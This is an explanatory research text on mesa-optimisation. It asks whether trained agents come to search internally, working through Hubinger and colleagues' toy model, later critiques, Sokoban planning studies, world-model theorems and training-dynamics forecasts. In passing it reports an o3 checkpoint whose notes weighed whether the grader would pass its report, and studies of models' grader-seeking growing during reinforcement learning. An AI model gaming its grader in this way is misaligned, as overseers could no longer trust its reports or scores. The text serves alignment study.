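| Control | Yes, on many tasks | Failures become less predictable over long sequences of actions |
| Behavioural | In some settings | The goal that best predicts behaviour varies between settings and checkpoints |
| Search | Yes, when options that the agent writes down determine what it does | The written comparison may not be what decides, and nobody has shown a full search within a single pass |

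The learning criterion is the easiest to meet. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and corrects the mistake has improved within the episode, as in-context reinforcement-learning agents do.

Under the 2019 definition, the o3 checkpoint is in one way a better candidate than the Sokoban network, because its standard appears in its notes, which consider whether the grader would pass an honest report. Researchers had to argue about whether the Sokoban network represents an objective at all. If the notes count as part of the agent, and the written evaluation influenced its choice, then the o3 checkpoint was acting as a mesa-optimiser in that episode. If only activations count, the evidence does not yet justify the label, because studies of language models' internals have found planned words and beliefs about graders, but not a comparison of plans.

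## The argument that capable agents will become mesa-optimisers

Present agents are at best debatable mesa-optimisers under the 2019 definition. The main reason to expect clearer cases among more capable agents comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who offered it as a hypothesis. Set out step by step, it has five premises:

1. Capable agents will have to act in many different situations, most of them new.
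2. In such situations, an agent that searches for a good action will do better than one that relies only on heuristics.
3. Agents will be able to afford the computation that search needs.
4. If agents that search do better, gradient descent will find them.
5. Programmers will not already have supplied the search.

If all five premises are true, training will turn capable agents into mesa-optimisers. Under a broad definition of the term, the premises are unnecessary because every capable agent counts as one.

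### Where the optimisation happens

Finding a good policy means selecting it from a vast number of possible policies. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. They suggest that any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can provide these bits in advance by tuning heuristics, or the agent can provide them by searching when it faces a particular situation.

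A taxi company has a similar choice. It can give its drivers written directions for every journey, or it can teach them to read a map. Directions are quicker to follow, but each set works for only one journey. Map-reading takes longer to teach but works for every journey, so it makes more sense the more journeys there are.

The 2019 paper turns this into a toy model. Training has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Building an agent that can apply $x$ bits of search at run time costs $f(x)$ bits. The other $P-f(x)$ bits go into heuristics. A heuristic for one kind of situation is useless in the others, so each kind gets only $(P-f(x))/N$. The agent can apply all of its search to whatever situation it is in, so nothing divides $x$ by $N$. The total for each situation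 is

$$T(x)=\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad f(x)\le P$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify $f$. Suppose that $P=1000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so each bit of search is harder to build than the last. Increasing $x$ then adds to the total at a rate of 1 and reduces the heuristics' contribution at a rate of $2x/N$. These rates are equal at $x=N/2$.

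| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best $x$ | Heuristic bits per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

In the last row, $N/2$ would be 50, but that much search would take 2,500 bits. Training has only 1,000, which limits search to $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, and leaves nothing for heuristics. Search supplies about 5% of the total when there are 10 kinds of situation and 77% when there are 50. There is no particular point in between at which the agent becomes a mesa-optimiser.

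### Gradual or sudden

The result is quite different if every bit of search takes the same number of bits to build, say $f(x)=40x$. Each bit of search then leaves $40/N$ fewer bits for the heuristics for each situation. If $N$ is below 40, this loss is larger than the one bit gained, so training builds no search. Above 40, the loss is smaller than the gain, so all 1000 bits go to search, giving $1000/40=25$ bits of search.

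The best agent at $N=39$ has only heuristics and a total of 25.6, while the best agent at $N=41$ only searches and has a total of 25. Performance barely changes, so a researcher who tracked only the agent's scores would miss the switch from heuristics to search.

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it is of any use, which would also make the change sudden. If any search at all takes 400 bits on top of $x^2$, building it is worthwhile only when $N$ is above 40, and at that point the best $x$ jumps from 0 to 20.

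Whether agents change gradually or suddenly therefore depends on how difficult search is to build, and the model provides no way to determine that difficulty for a real network.

In this model, more capable agents will search more only if they also face more varied tasks. Suppose that training becomes ten times longer, so $P=10{,}000$, while $N$ stays at 50. With the quadratic cost, the best $x$ is still 25, but heuristics now supply 187.5 bits, so search's share of the total drops from 77% to 12%. More training on the same tasks makes the agent better but less reliant on search. If $N$ also grows tenfold, to 500, the best agent relies entirely on search and gets 100 bits from it, whereas an agent using only heuristics would get 20.

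### How different are the situations?

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions and that $N$ is vague. An environment may always look the same in outline and differ only in its details. If a hundred mazes fall into ten groups of ten, and a single rule works for all the mazes in each group, $N$ is effectively 10 rather than 100. With the quadratic cost, lowering $N$ from 100 to 10 reduces search from all of the agent's total to a twentieth of it.

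The numbers above also depend on the assumption that the effort of building search doesn't vary with $N$, because a search algorithm is much the same wherever an agent uses it. This is reasonable for the part that compares options. But search also needs a world model to predict where each option leads, and an agent may have to learn a good part of that model separately for each kind of situation. If so, some of the effort of building search also rises with the variety of situations, and the case for search is weaker than it appears from those numbers.

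The model also leaves out how training arrives at the best agent. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, has a toy model of that process. Its main example is reward-seeking, where a language model reasons about how its grader will score it, but according to the post, much of the discussion applies to any pattern of reasoning that helps in enough training environments. Search could be one such pattern.

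The agent sometimes uses a general strategy and sometimes a local skill that suits one environment. Training makes whichever earns more reward more common, and both get better with practice. If $p$ is the probability of using the general strategy, and $s_g$ and $s_l$ are the average rewards from the general strategy and the local skill, the core of such a model is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\propto p(1-p)(s_g-s_l)$$

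Suppose an agent uses the general strategy in 1% of its attempts and succeeds 60% of the time with it, compared with 50% for the local skill. The agent starts to use the general strategy more often. But the local skill gets 99% of the practice at first, and if its success rate catches up before the general strategy takes over, the shift stops. More environments help the general strategy because what the agent learns about it in one environment carries over to the others. Above some critical number of environments, the general strategy takes over. This number is higher when the strategy is rarer at the start, and plotting the two against each other on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line.

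This depends on the general strategy transferring at least as well as the local skills, and either performing better on average at the start or improving faster. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the resources each strategy uses. If a general strategy performs as well as a hundred local skills, it should win because it uses fewer resources, even if it was rare at first. If it only works on top of the local skills, the agent would do better to improve those. The 2019 model has the opposite fault, since it includes the resources used by search but not the process of training.

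Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and tests it on different training set-ups and models. Such measurements could help show whether variety in training favours general strategies. Even if it does, search is only one of many general strategies. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and isn't reward-seeking. Arithmetic isn't a search over plans either. Similarly, a network that trains on very varied mazes might just learn to fill in dead ends instead of searching over plans.

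### Pressures towards search

Training's tendency to favour simple policies could also push it towards search, because a search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. In a maze with 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits. A route-finding program of 500 characters, at 8 bits each, takes 4,000 bits and also solves every other maze. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce a mesa-optimiser even if the agent trained in only one maze. But compression needs structure to exploit, so a network that has to memorise random labels would gain nothing from it.

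It isn't obvious how strong this preference for simplicity is in reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a prediction that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Simplicity therefore seems to matter most early in training, before more complex policies that earn more reward replace the simple ones. This early preference could favour a search procedure that is simpler than the heuristics it replaces, while a more complicated one would be favoured only once it brought enough extra reward.

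Human evolution, the usual example of mesa-optimisation, involved an additional pressure towards compactness. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so it can't set each connection separately. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Anyone arguing that training will produce planners because evolution did should allow for this difference.

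Greater network capacity can make learned search more or less likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including more kinds of search, but a network too small to memorise everything is under more pressure to compress, which can also favour search. Memory more clearly favours search, because an agent that can save partial results can continue a long computation at the next step.

Transformers have no separate memory of this kind, but given the full record of an episode, they can usually recompute whatever a recurrent network would have stored. Participants in the 2020 discussion of learning within an episode found one exception. Suppose a player picks a secret number, announces a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and must later reveal the number. A recurrent network can store the number. A transformer can't recover it from the announcement unless its input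 also includes the random bits it used to pick the number. This limitation is minor for a language model that writes notes to itself.

The presence of people may also make mesa-optimisers more likely. People often plan, so a network may need to represent planning to predict what they will do, and it could then use the same machinery to make its own plans. Training on human text would create this pressure even if the task had nothing to do with people. Hubinger later wrote that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers".

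### Pressures against it

Gradient descent may never produce the best available algorithm, because it changes a network in small steps, most of which have to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if a path of mostly improving steps leads to it. A partly learned search algorithm may not improve performance. For example, an agent that generates routes but can't yet tell good ones from bad may do worse than an agent with a few good habits.

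The Sokoban network's procedure looks easier to learn, because each part could plausibly help before the others exist. Extending a route by one square is useful even if the network can't yet abandon a route that hits a wall. It is unknown whether the same is true of more general kinds of search.

Penalties on running time also discourage search. They reward an agent for answering quickly, so training more strongly favours heuristics prepared in advance. If the agent in the quadratic example has time for only 10 bits of search, the best total at $N=100$ drops from 31.6 to 19, and heuristics supply nearly half of it. Developers apply this kind of pressure to language models when they penalise long reasoning. *Physics of RL* treats such penalties as an exception to its claim that training always rewards reward-seeking.

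The 2019 paper conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy each found a counterexample to a closely related claim. Hubinger's uses an agent that searches, while Kosoy's uses one that controls without searching. So pressure to save computation may make mesa-optimisers rarer, but it can't be relied on to exclude them.

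Programmers can also reduce the benefit of learned search by writing a search procedure themselves, as AlphaZero's programmers did. The toy model doesn't capture this effect, because a hand-written search that supplied 20 bits in every situation would raise the total by 20 and leave the best $x$ unchanged. In practice, extra bits help less once the agent is choosing well, so a network that works alongside a good tree search has little to gain from learning another one.

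Keeping each system's tasks narrow would be the most direct way to avoid mesa-optimisers, because it would make premise 1 (that capable agents face great variety) false. Hubinger and colleagues mention building many specialised services that together do what one general system would. But developers of language models have mostly chosen to train one model for many kinds of work.

### Learning that can't wait for training

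Hubinger has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the resources search requires. Gradient descent can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it and received a reward. If the agent has to work something out to act well now, the network must do that itself.

Suppose a maze agent finds that a familiar corridor has collapsed. Training could later teach it a better route, but it has to choose a direction before any update arrives. If every maze is new, the agent may never get to use the route it learns.

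Hubinger stated the argument more precisely in the 2020 discussion. Suppose that any policy that performs close to optimally with a realistic amount of computation must carry out some operation $X$. Then a trained agent that performs that well must carry out $X$. Gradient descent can't carry out $X$ instead, because it updates the network only after the network has responded to a situation. The limit on computation matters because training might otherwise store all the answers in a table.

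Another participant objected that programmers can update the weights after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. A recurrent network trained on bandits this way would probably still learn to learn, so the delay didn't seem to be the real explanation. Hubinger replied that even these updates come after the action they concern. The objector accepted this but thought it left very little for the argument to explain, because learning normally means a lasting change, which affects the agent only from the next step onwards. By then, gradient descent could in principle have made the same change to the weights.

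On this view, networks learn within an episode because weight updates are too slow and clumsy to keep track of what has just happened. Such learning would be most likely when a weak training algorithm faces a hard task. It would also be less inevitable than Hubinger's argument suggests, because a better training algorithm might reduce the need for it.

Hubinger gave the example of language modelling, saying that to continue a prompt, a model must immediately infer what the writer is trying to do. The objector agreed, and imagined giving a model new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs. But this kind of learning doesn't require the network to contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

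The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than premise 2, that search beats heuristics. Rohin Shah compared an agent that learns from a bandit's payouts to one that plays the video game Pong and looks at the ball before it moves. Both need information that isn't available until they act, and Hubinger agreed that this was the same point. To establish that such agents search, one must also show that $X$ includes comparing options. In a simple bandit, $X$ may only involve counting wins and losses.

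### Are heuristics enough?

Some researchers deny premise 2, arguing that a large enough collection of heuristics may do well on any realistic task. They cite DeepMind's AlphaStar, which probably played StarCraft II without evaluating many possibilities before each action. They also cite humans, who on one account outdid other species because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge over generations, rather than because individuals are especially good at searching for solutions.

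In a discussion of the 2019 paper, a parent replied with the example of a child learning logic puzzles. The child starts a new game with a lot of trial and error, going back whenever a line of moves fails. With practice, she recognises solutions earlier, sometimes at once. When the puzzles get harder, her intuitions stop working and she goes back to trial and error. In a later exchange, another defender of search argued that people could not have built steam engines from heuristics alone, unless they had first acquired those heuristics through long trial and error.

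The point about culture is weaker than it looks, because somebody had to discover the knowledge that later generations copied. But it does show that much of the search can happen outside the individual, as it does when gradient descent finds a heuristic. The child's experience fits premise 2 better than either extreme does. She relies on heuristics where she has had enough practice, and searches when they don't cover the problem. If capable agents are similar, how much they search will depend on how often people give them problems beyond their experience, and people will presumably want to use the most capable agents for those problems.

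Someone can accept all five premises and still doubt that such agents will fit the 2019 picture of a search procedure guided by one objective. People search, but they are often unsure what they want, and they change their minds. A person may plan for years to have a family and then decide to devote their life to public service. A trained agent might likewise have broad abilities but no single objective that guides it in new situations.

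A defender of the 2019 picture asked whether an untidy design would be more efficient. If it weren't, developers could use interpretability tools to make agents keep their objective separate. The sceptic suspected that it would be more efficient, mainly because animals seem to be built that way, but wasn't sure. The sceptic's objection doesn't challenge the forecast that agents will search, but it makes it less likely that researchers will find one objective to inspect and correct. The sceptic thought untidy agents might be either safer or more dangerous.

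### Would gradient descent select for search?

Premise 4, that gradient descent will find agents that search, drew the most detailed criticism. In 2022 a critic argued that the argument from compression confuses short programs with programs that training favours. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it repeatedly until it happens to be in order, but with ten cards this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their time is expensive, so they often write an explicit search with a simple objective.

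Gradient descent works under different conditions. The network's designers fix its size and the number of steps it can take, and training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits. A shorter description has no advantage, because the network has the same number of weights whatever it computes. The critic therefore expected something more like a spread of heuristics, possibly of a kind people have no good intuitions about. The critic concluded that a system that writes computer programs might be riskier than an agent that gradient descent trains from start to finish, because the programs would tend to use explicit search, as programs written by people do.

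Wentworth and others replied that gradient descent favours simple solutions indirectly. More settings of the weights produce a given simple behaviour than a given complicated one, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to arrive at something simple. The critic answered with the example of a network made of a single matrix. In that network, some simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights than any one complicated behaviour, but there are so many more complicated behaviours that training would hardly ever arrive at a simple one. This example doesn't refute the reply, because real networks have many layers and show some preference for simple functions. It does show that the preference has to be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complicated behaviours.

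Wentworth also argued that general-purpose search is more compact and more useful than the critic allowed, for two reasons. A search procedure can call itself to solve the parts of a problem, and an agent can use a general method to generate its own heuristics. For example, an agent looking for a route through a maze can first imagine the maze without walls, then use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which corridors to try first. Ignoring a constraint works for many problems besides mazes, so this one method can replace many separate heuristics.

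This is a good reason to think that an agent that had learned general-purpose search would do well, but a weaker reason to expect gradient descent to produce one. A procedure that calls itself and invents its own heuristics seems harder to build through small changes that each improve performance than a spreading signal in a Sokoban network. Premise 4 is therefore the least secure of the five for computation within a single pass through a network.

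### Can agents afford to search?

The same critic also denied premise 3, that agents will have the resources to search. Evaluating each option takes computation and memory that a network could have used for better heuristics. If it has time for only 50 sequential steps to choose among a thousand moves, it can't examine the moves one after another. It could examine some in parallel, but that also uses capacity.

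The critic made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Without shortcuts, heuristics have no advantage, so even a slight preference for simplicity could favour search. The objection is also weaker against a search that uses heuristics to decide what to examine. People solving difficult problems, for example, may consider only a few dozen possibilities and spend most of their time on analogies and smaller problems.

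Wentworth would call that search and the critic would not, so some of their disagreement about what training selects for is about what the word "search" means. A perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option, and nobody could tell it apart from an ideal controller.

Written reasoning has changed this debate more than either side's arguments have. A language model that writes thousands of tokens runs its network thousands of times, so a limit of 50 steps per pass doesn't limit the whole computation to 50 steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis's models traced much longer routes when they wrote out their reasoning than when they didn't. Premise 3 is now fairly secure for agents that reason at length. The critic's point still applies to search inside a single pass, which matters for safety because people can't simply read that search.

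### Will programmers supply the planning?

Steven Byrnes denies premise 5 because he expects people to write planning into the code of powerful future systems. Lee Sharkey leans towards accepting the premise.

Language-model agents are evidence against Byrnes's forecast, at least for now. Their developers generally give them tools and time to reason, and let training determine how they plan. The most powerful future systems may work differently. If Byrnes is right about those, then like AlphaZero, they will search without being mesa-optimisers under the 2019 definition.

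## Checking the timing argument against evidence

If the argument is right, agents should learn to plan when they train on varied tasks and have enough memory and capacity, and more capable agents should plan more. Researchers can check these predictions on existing systems. Most of the evidence concerns planning rather than search in the 2019 sense, because it is much easier to show that a network forms plans than that it compares them. So the evidence can show when some ingredients of a mesa-optimiser appear, but not necessarily when mesa-optimisers do.

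### When planning appears during training

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on copies of a Sokoban agent saved every million steps for the first 50 million, a fifth of its training. The researchers measured how well probes could read each copy's plan from its activations, and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when it had to stand still for five steps first. The two measurements rose together, and the agent gained reliably from the extra time only once its plans were fairly well formed.

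We would expect this if the agent used the time to improve its plan. But nearly everything about a network improves early in training, so two measurements can rise together even if neither depends on the other. A more convincing test would compare copies of the agent that solve equally many levels but have plans of different quality.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed a similar agent for 2 billion training steps. They measured the benefit of thinking time as the agent's success rate with eight thinking steps minus its success rate with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of training, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The table compares the number of new medium levels solved by the agent without thinking time and by the ResNet, which has no memory.

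| Training steps | DRC | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 59.4% |

The agent was already getting most of the benefit of planning when it still failed about half of the medium levels, so planning was part of how it became good at the game.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the benefit of forced waiting later declines on medium levels because the network learned better heuristics for *when* to think. Forced waiting would then add less because the agent was already taking the time it needed. The decline could also reflect heuristics replacing planning. The 2019 toy model predicts something like this, since longer training on the same tasks makes its agent rely less on search.

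The benefit of thinking steps could also have declined because the agent failed fewer levels without them, leaving less room for improvement. At the end of training, six thinking steps gave a net gain of 4.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the 23.4% of levels that the agent otherwise failed. At 100 million steps into training, when the agent failed 52.1%, a gain of the same proportion would have been over 10 points. The benefit can therefore halve without any change in how much the agent relies on planning.

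Researchers could test this by erasing the stored plan in copies of the network saved at different points in training, as they did with the path channels of the finished network. If the network had come to rely on heuristics for medium levels, erasing the plan should do less harm at 2 billion steps than at 200 million.

### Capacity and memory

Planning did not require a large network. The main DRC has 1.29 million weights, while the smallest language model that Maar and colleagues tested for planned rhymes has about a billion. An even smaller DRC, with 0.99 million weights, also forms plans, improves them when given more time, and paces before it starts pushing boxes, though its plans are good mainly in the short term.

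The smaller network has about three quarters as many weights, but it also has one layer instead of three and runs through it once per move instead of three times, so it does a ninth as many rounds of updating per move. Its short plans may be due more to this than to the number of weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about capacity in the usual sense.

Planning also did not require general capability, since these networks can only play Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, yet Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC that same year. If the DRC counts as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues overestimated how advanced a system has to be. But they also thought that producing a mesa-optimiser at the time would probably take a purpose-built set-up, and the DRC's set-up is close to that. Its memory has the same layout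 as the board, and it was trained on a game in which moving without planning can make a level unsolvable.

The evidence on memory mostly fits the prediction. The ResNet has 3.07 million weights, more than twice as many as the main DRC, but after 2 billion steps it solved fewer medium levels than the DRC had at 500 million. The ResNet also represents a plan, but it has to work the plan out again at every move. So memory seems to help an agent build on its plans, though an agent can have a plan without it. The two networks differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much of the gap memory explains.

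### Variety

The prediction about variety matters most to the argument, but the Sokoban experiments barely test it. Both groups trained their agents on the same 900,000 levels, and neither tried training on fewer levels to see whether planning disappeared. It is also unclear how varied the levels are. Each has a different layout, but all follow the same rules, so they could count as 900,000 kinds of situation or as one.

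A direct test would be to train copies of the same network for the same length of time on ten levels, a thousand levels or the full collection. A network trained on only ten levels could memorise the moves. If it formed plans anyway, something other than the variety of levels would have to explain them, such as the structure of its memory.

There is some evidence that the procedure isn't tied to the situations in training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested the agent on levels with no player on the board, where the agent could not affect anything. The network still worked out routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost them. The paper also reports signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man.

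The Sokoban study leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits the agent's method unusually well, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start planning a route from either end. A robot tidying a house has no equally obvious end states to work back from.

There is more theory about the effects of varied training on language models. In December 2026, Apollo Research published a framework for measuring training pressures, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

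Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts at problems, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a skill that works in only one of them gets practised in up to 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 100,000 attempts in both cases, provided the model uses it and what it learns in one environment carries over to the others.

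*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where strategies carried over better between environments that resembled each other. Its author warns against taking the details seriously and thinks it would be hopeless to test the model on existing large training runs. He or she instead recommends small experiments with language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, how well each strategy works and transfers.

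The available experiments don't isolate the effect of variety. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's preference for its grader grew during reinforcement learning. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so the difference in results neither supports nor refutes the prediction. Both experiments concern reward-seeking, which can be a habit rather than a result of planning. Comparing options before acting is also useful in many environments, so the same pressure could favour planning, but planning would have to compete with every other strategy that transfers well.

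### Do general agents need a world model?

To plan, an agent must predict where its actions lead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve enough different goals must have learned the information needed for these predictions, even if nobody gave it a world model.

Their environment has a finite number of states. For each pair of states, each action has a probability, fixed over time, of taking the agent from the first to the second. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

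A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also specify the action to take there. A goal may consist of several simple goals that the agent must achieve in order, and their number is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

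The agent's policy $\pi$ takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes that, for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction $\delta$:

$$\Pr(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\psi\mid\pi')$$

Anyone who can query such an agent can then calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability $p$, with an error of at most

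$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p(1-p)}$$

The method makes the agent bet on an outcome. Suppose a maze has a slippery square from which a move north works 70% of the time, and an investigator wants to discover this figure. The investigator gives the agent a goal that involves trying the move 50 times, returning to the square after each attempt. The agent achieves the goal if its first action is a step left and at most $k$ attempts work, or if its first action is a step right and more than $k$ work.

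A competent agent steps right when $k$ is 30 and left when $k$ is 40. The better first step changes at $k=35$, and $35/50$ is 0.7. The investigator only has to vary $k$ and watch the first step, without trying the slippery square.

Each attempt adds two simple goals, one for making the move from the square and one for where it leads. Together with the first step, this gives a depth of 101. At that depth, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent with $\delta=0.1$. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error can be as large as 0.205, but a depth of 10,001 would reduce this limit to about 0.02. An agent can therefore fail most long tasks and still have to encode an accurate model. It doesn't have to know much about rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

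The bound guarantees nothing if an agent fails completely at some goals, as real agents may. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals however much data they had trained on, but the extracted models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

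The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at one-step goals, its policy sets no useful limits on the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random. This brings it closer to language-model agents, which usually do both. When an agent acts partly at random, the investigator must check which first step it favours. In the slippery-square example with $\delta=0.1$, the error bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

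For random policies, the extension also requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent that chose its first step by tossing a coin would win the bet half the time, whatever $k$ was. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, so if $\delta$ could be one half or more, the agent would meet the requirement even though its choices revealed nothing about the square. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent only at a narrower set of goals, each with two alternatives.

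### A model without a planner

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. For the slippery square, the entry would be "right" for every $k$ up to 34 and "left" from 35 onwards. An investigator could work out the 70% from where the entries change, but an agent using the table would only look up actions, without predicting anything.

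The theorem makes the timing argument somewhat stronger. One objection to the 2019 toy model was that search needs a world model, which may be hard to learn. If an agent that can achieve many long goals has to learn the information in that model anyway, then it only needs to learn a procedure for using the information to search. But the information might be spread across thousands of heuristics in a form that a search procedure couldn't use.

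The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment, whereas the timing argument relies on agents facing new situations of all kinds, including environments that work differently. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adapting to changes in the environment takes additional knowledge about what causes what.

### Moving computation to run time

In the 2019 toy model, every additional bit of search takes training effort to build. This assumption is reasonable for a network that has to finish its search within a fixed number of layers, but a reasoning model can search for longer with the same weights by writing more.

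Choosing the best of $m$ options provides at most $\log_2 m$ bits. Suppose that learning a search procedure costs $c$ bits of training once, and that the agent can then use it for as long as it has time. Search is worthwhile if these bits outweigh the heuristics that the agent gives up in each of its $N$ kinds of situation:

$$\log_2 m>\frac{c}{N}$$

If $c$ is 400, an agent with time to compare about a thousand options needs more than 40 kinds of situation before search is worthwhile, while one with time to compare a million needs more than 20. Longer run time makes search worthwhile with less variety, but here halving the requirement took a thousand times as many comparisons. A search that breaks a problem into parts could do much better, though extra options don't help a search that can't tell good ones from bad.

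The Sokoban agent is a small example of the same trade. Its second billion training steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 6.2 percentage points. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the finished agent's success rate by 4.7 points without changing any weights.

Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban agent's changes of plan with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in writing. Taufeeque and colleagues made a similar comparison for their agent's pacing. The Sokoban networks and DeepSeek-R1 all learned to use extra time without having a built-in planner. But DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people correct themselves, while the Sokoban networks started from random weights.

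Because of this shift, the amount of search an agent does depends on how long developers and users let it reason, as well as on its training. A forecast based only on training would miss this. The shift strengthens the case that capable agents will search in writing, but it may weaken the pressure to learn search within a single forward pass, since a model that can write out its options has less need to compare them in its activations.

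### Larger models

If planning grows with capability, it should be more common in larger models. The evidence from the studies of planned rhymes is mixed. Even the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested did little planning when it wrote couplets. Ma and Rui found only one model that relied on the line break, Gemma-3-27B, and it is less than half the size of Llama-3.1-70B, which did not rely on it. Size seems to predict whether a model can represent a coming rhyme more reliably than whether it uses that representation.

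Results on Xu and colleagues' route-finding puzzle fit the prediction somewhat better. Without writing out any steps, GPT-5.4 handled longer branches than even a fine-tuned GPT-4o. But these models differ in much more than size, and the puzzle can be solved by working backwards along a single path.

None of these studies measured whether larger models compare options more often in their written reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same problems and the same number of tokens, then editing the evaluations the models write for each option. If the larger models' choices followed the edited evaluations more often, that would be good evidence that real comparison increases with size.

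### Why the evidence gives no date

To predict when search will become common, it would help to know how common it is now and how much extra reward it brings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used these two quantities to forecast how a language model's behaviour would change during reinforcement learning, and checked the forecasts against 318 training runs. The report found that this method worked better than looking only at how common a behaviour was beforehand.

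Let $\pi$ now be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let $g$ be the difference in average advantage between attempts with it and attempts without it. Advantage means how far an attempt's score is above or below average, on a standardised scale. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour then change at roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The researchers estimated it from one run and reused it for others. A rare behaviour spreads slowly because training seldom gets the chance to reward it.

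If $g$ stays constant, this equation implies that the starting share has a very large effect on timing. The table gives the training needed for a behaviour to reach half of all attempts, in units of $1/(2\kappa\eta g)$.

| Starting share | Training needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |

Someone who misjudged the starting share by a factor of ten would therefore be wrong about the timing by a factor of about eight or nine. Researchers could estimate this share for written search by testing how often a model's comparisons affect its choices. For search inside a single pass, they would first need a reliable way to recognise it. The advantage $g$ is unlikely to stay constant, since an agent's heuristics improve with practice and may catch up.

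Even a good estimate of these quantities would apply to only one training recipe and one set of tasks. Developers change both between models, and may also write the search themselves or penalise long reasoning. To turn the estimate into a calendar date, we would also have to predict those decisions.

The date also depends on the definition of a mesa-optimiser. If finding a workable route for each box counts as search, an agent trained by reinforcement learning was probably a mesa-optimiser by 2019. If a network has to compare the values of several complete plans in its activations, there is no clear case yet, so there is no trend to extrapolate.
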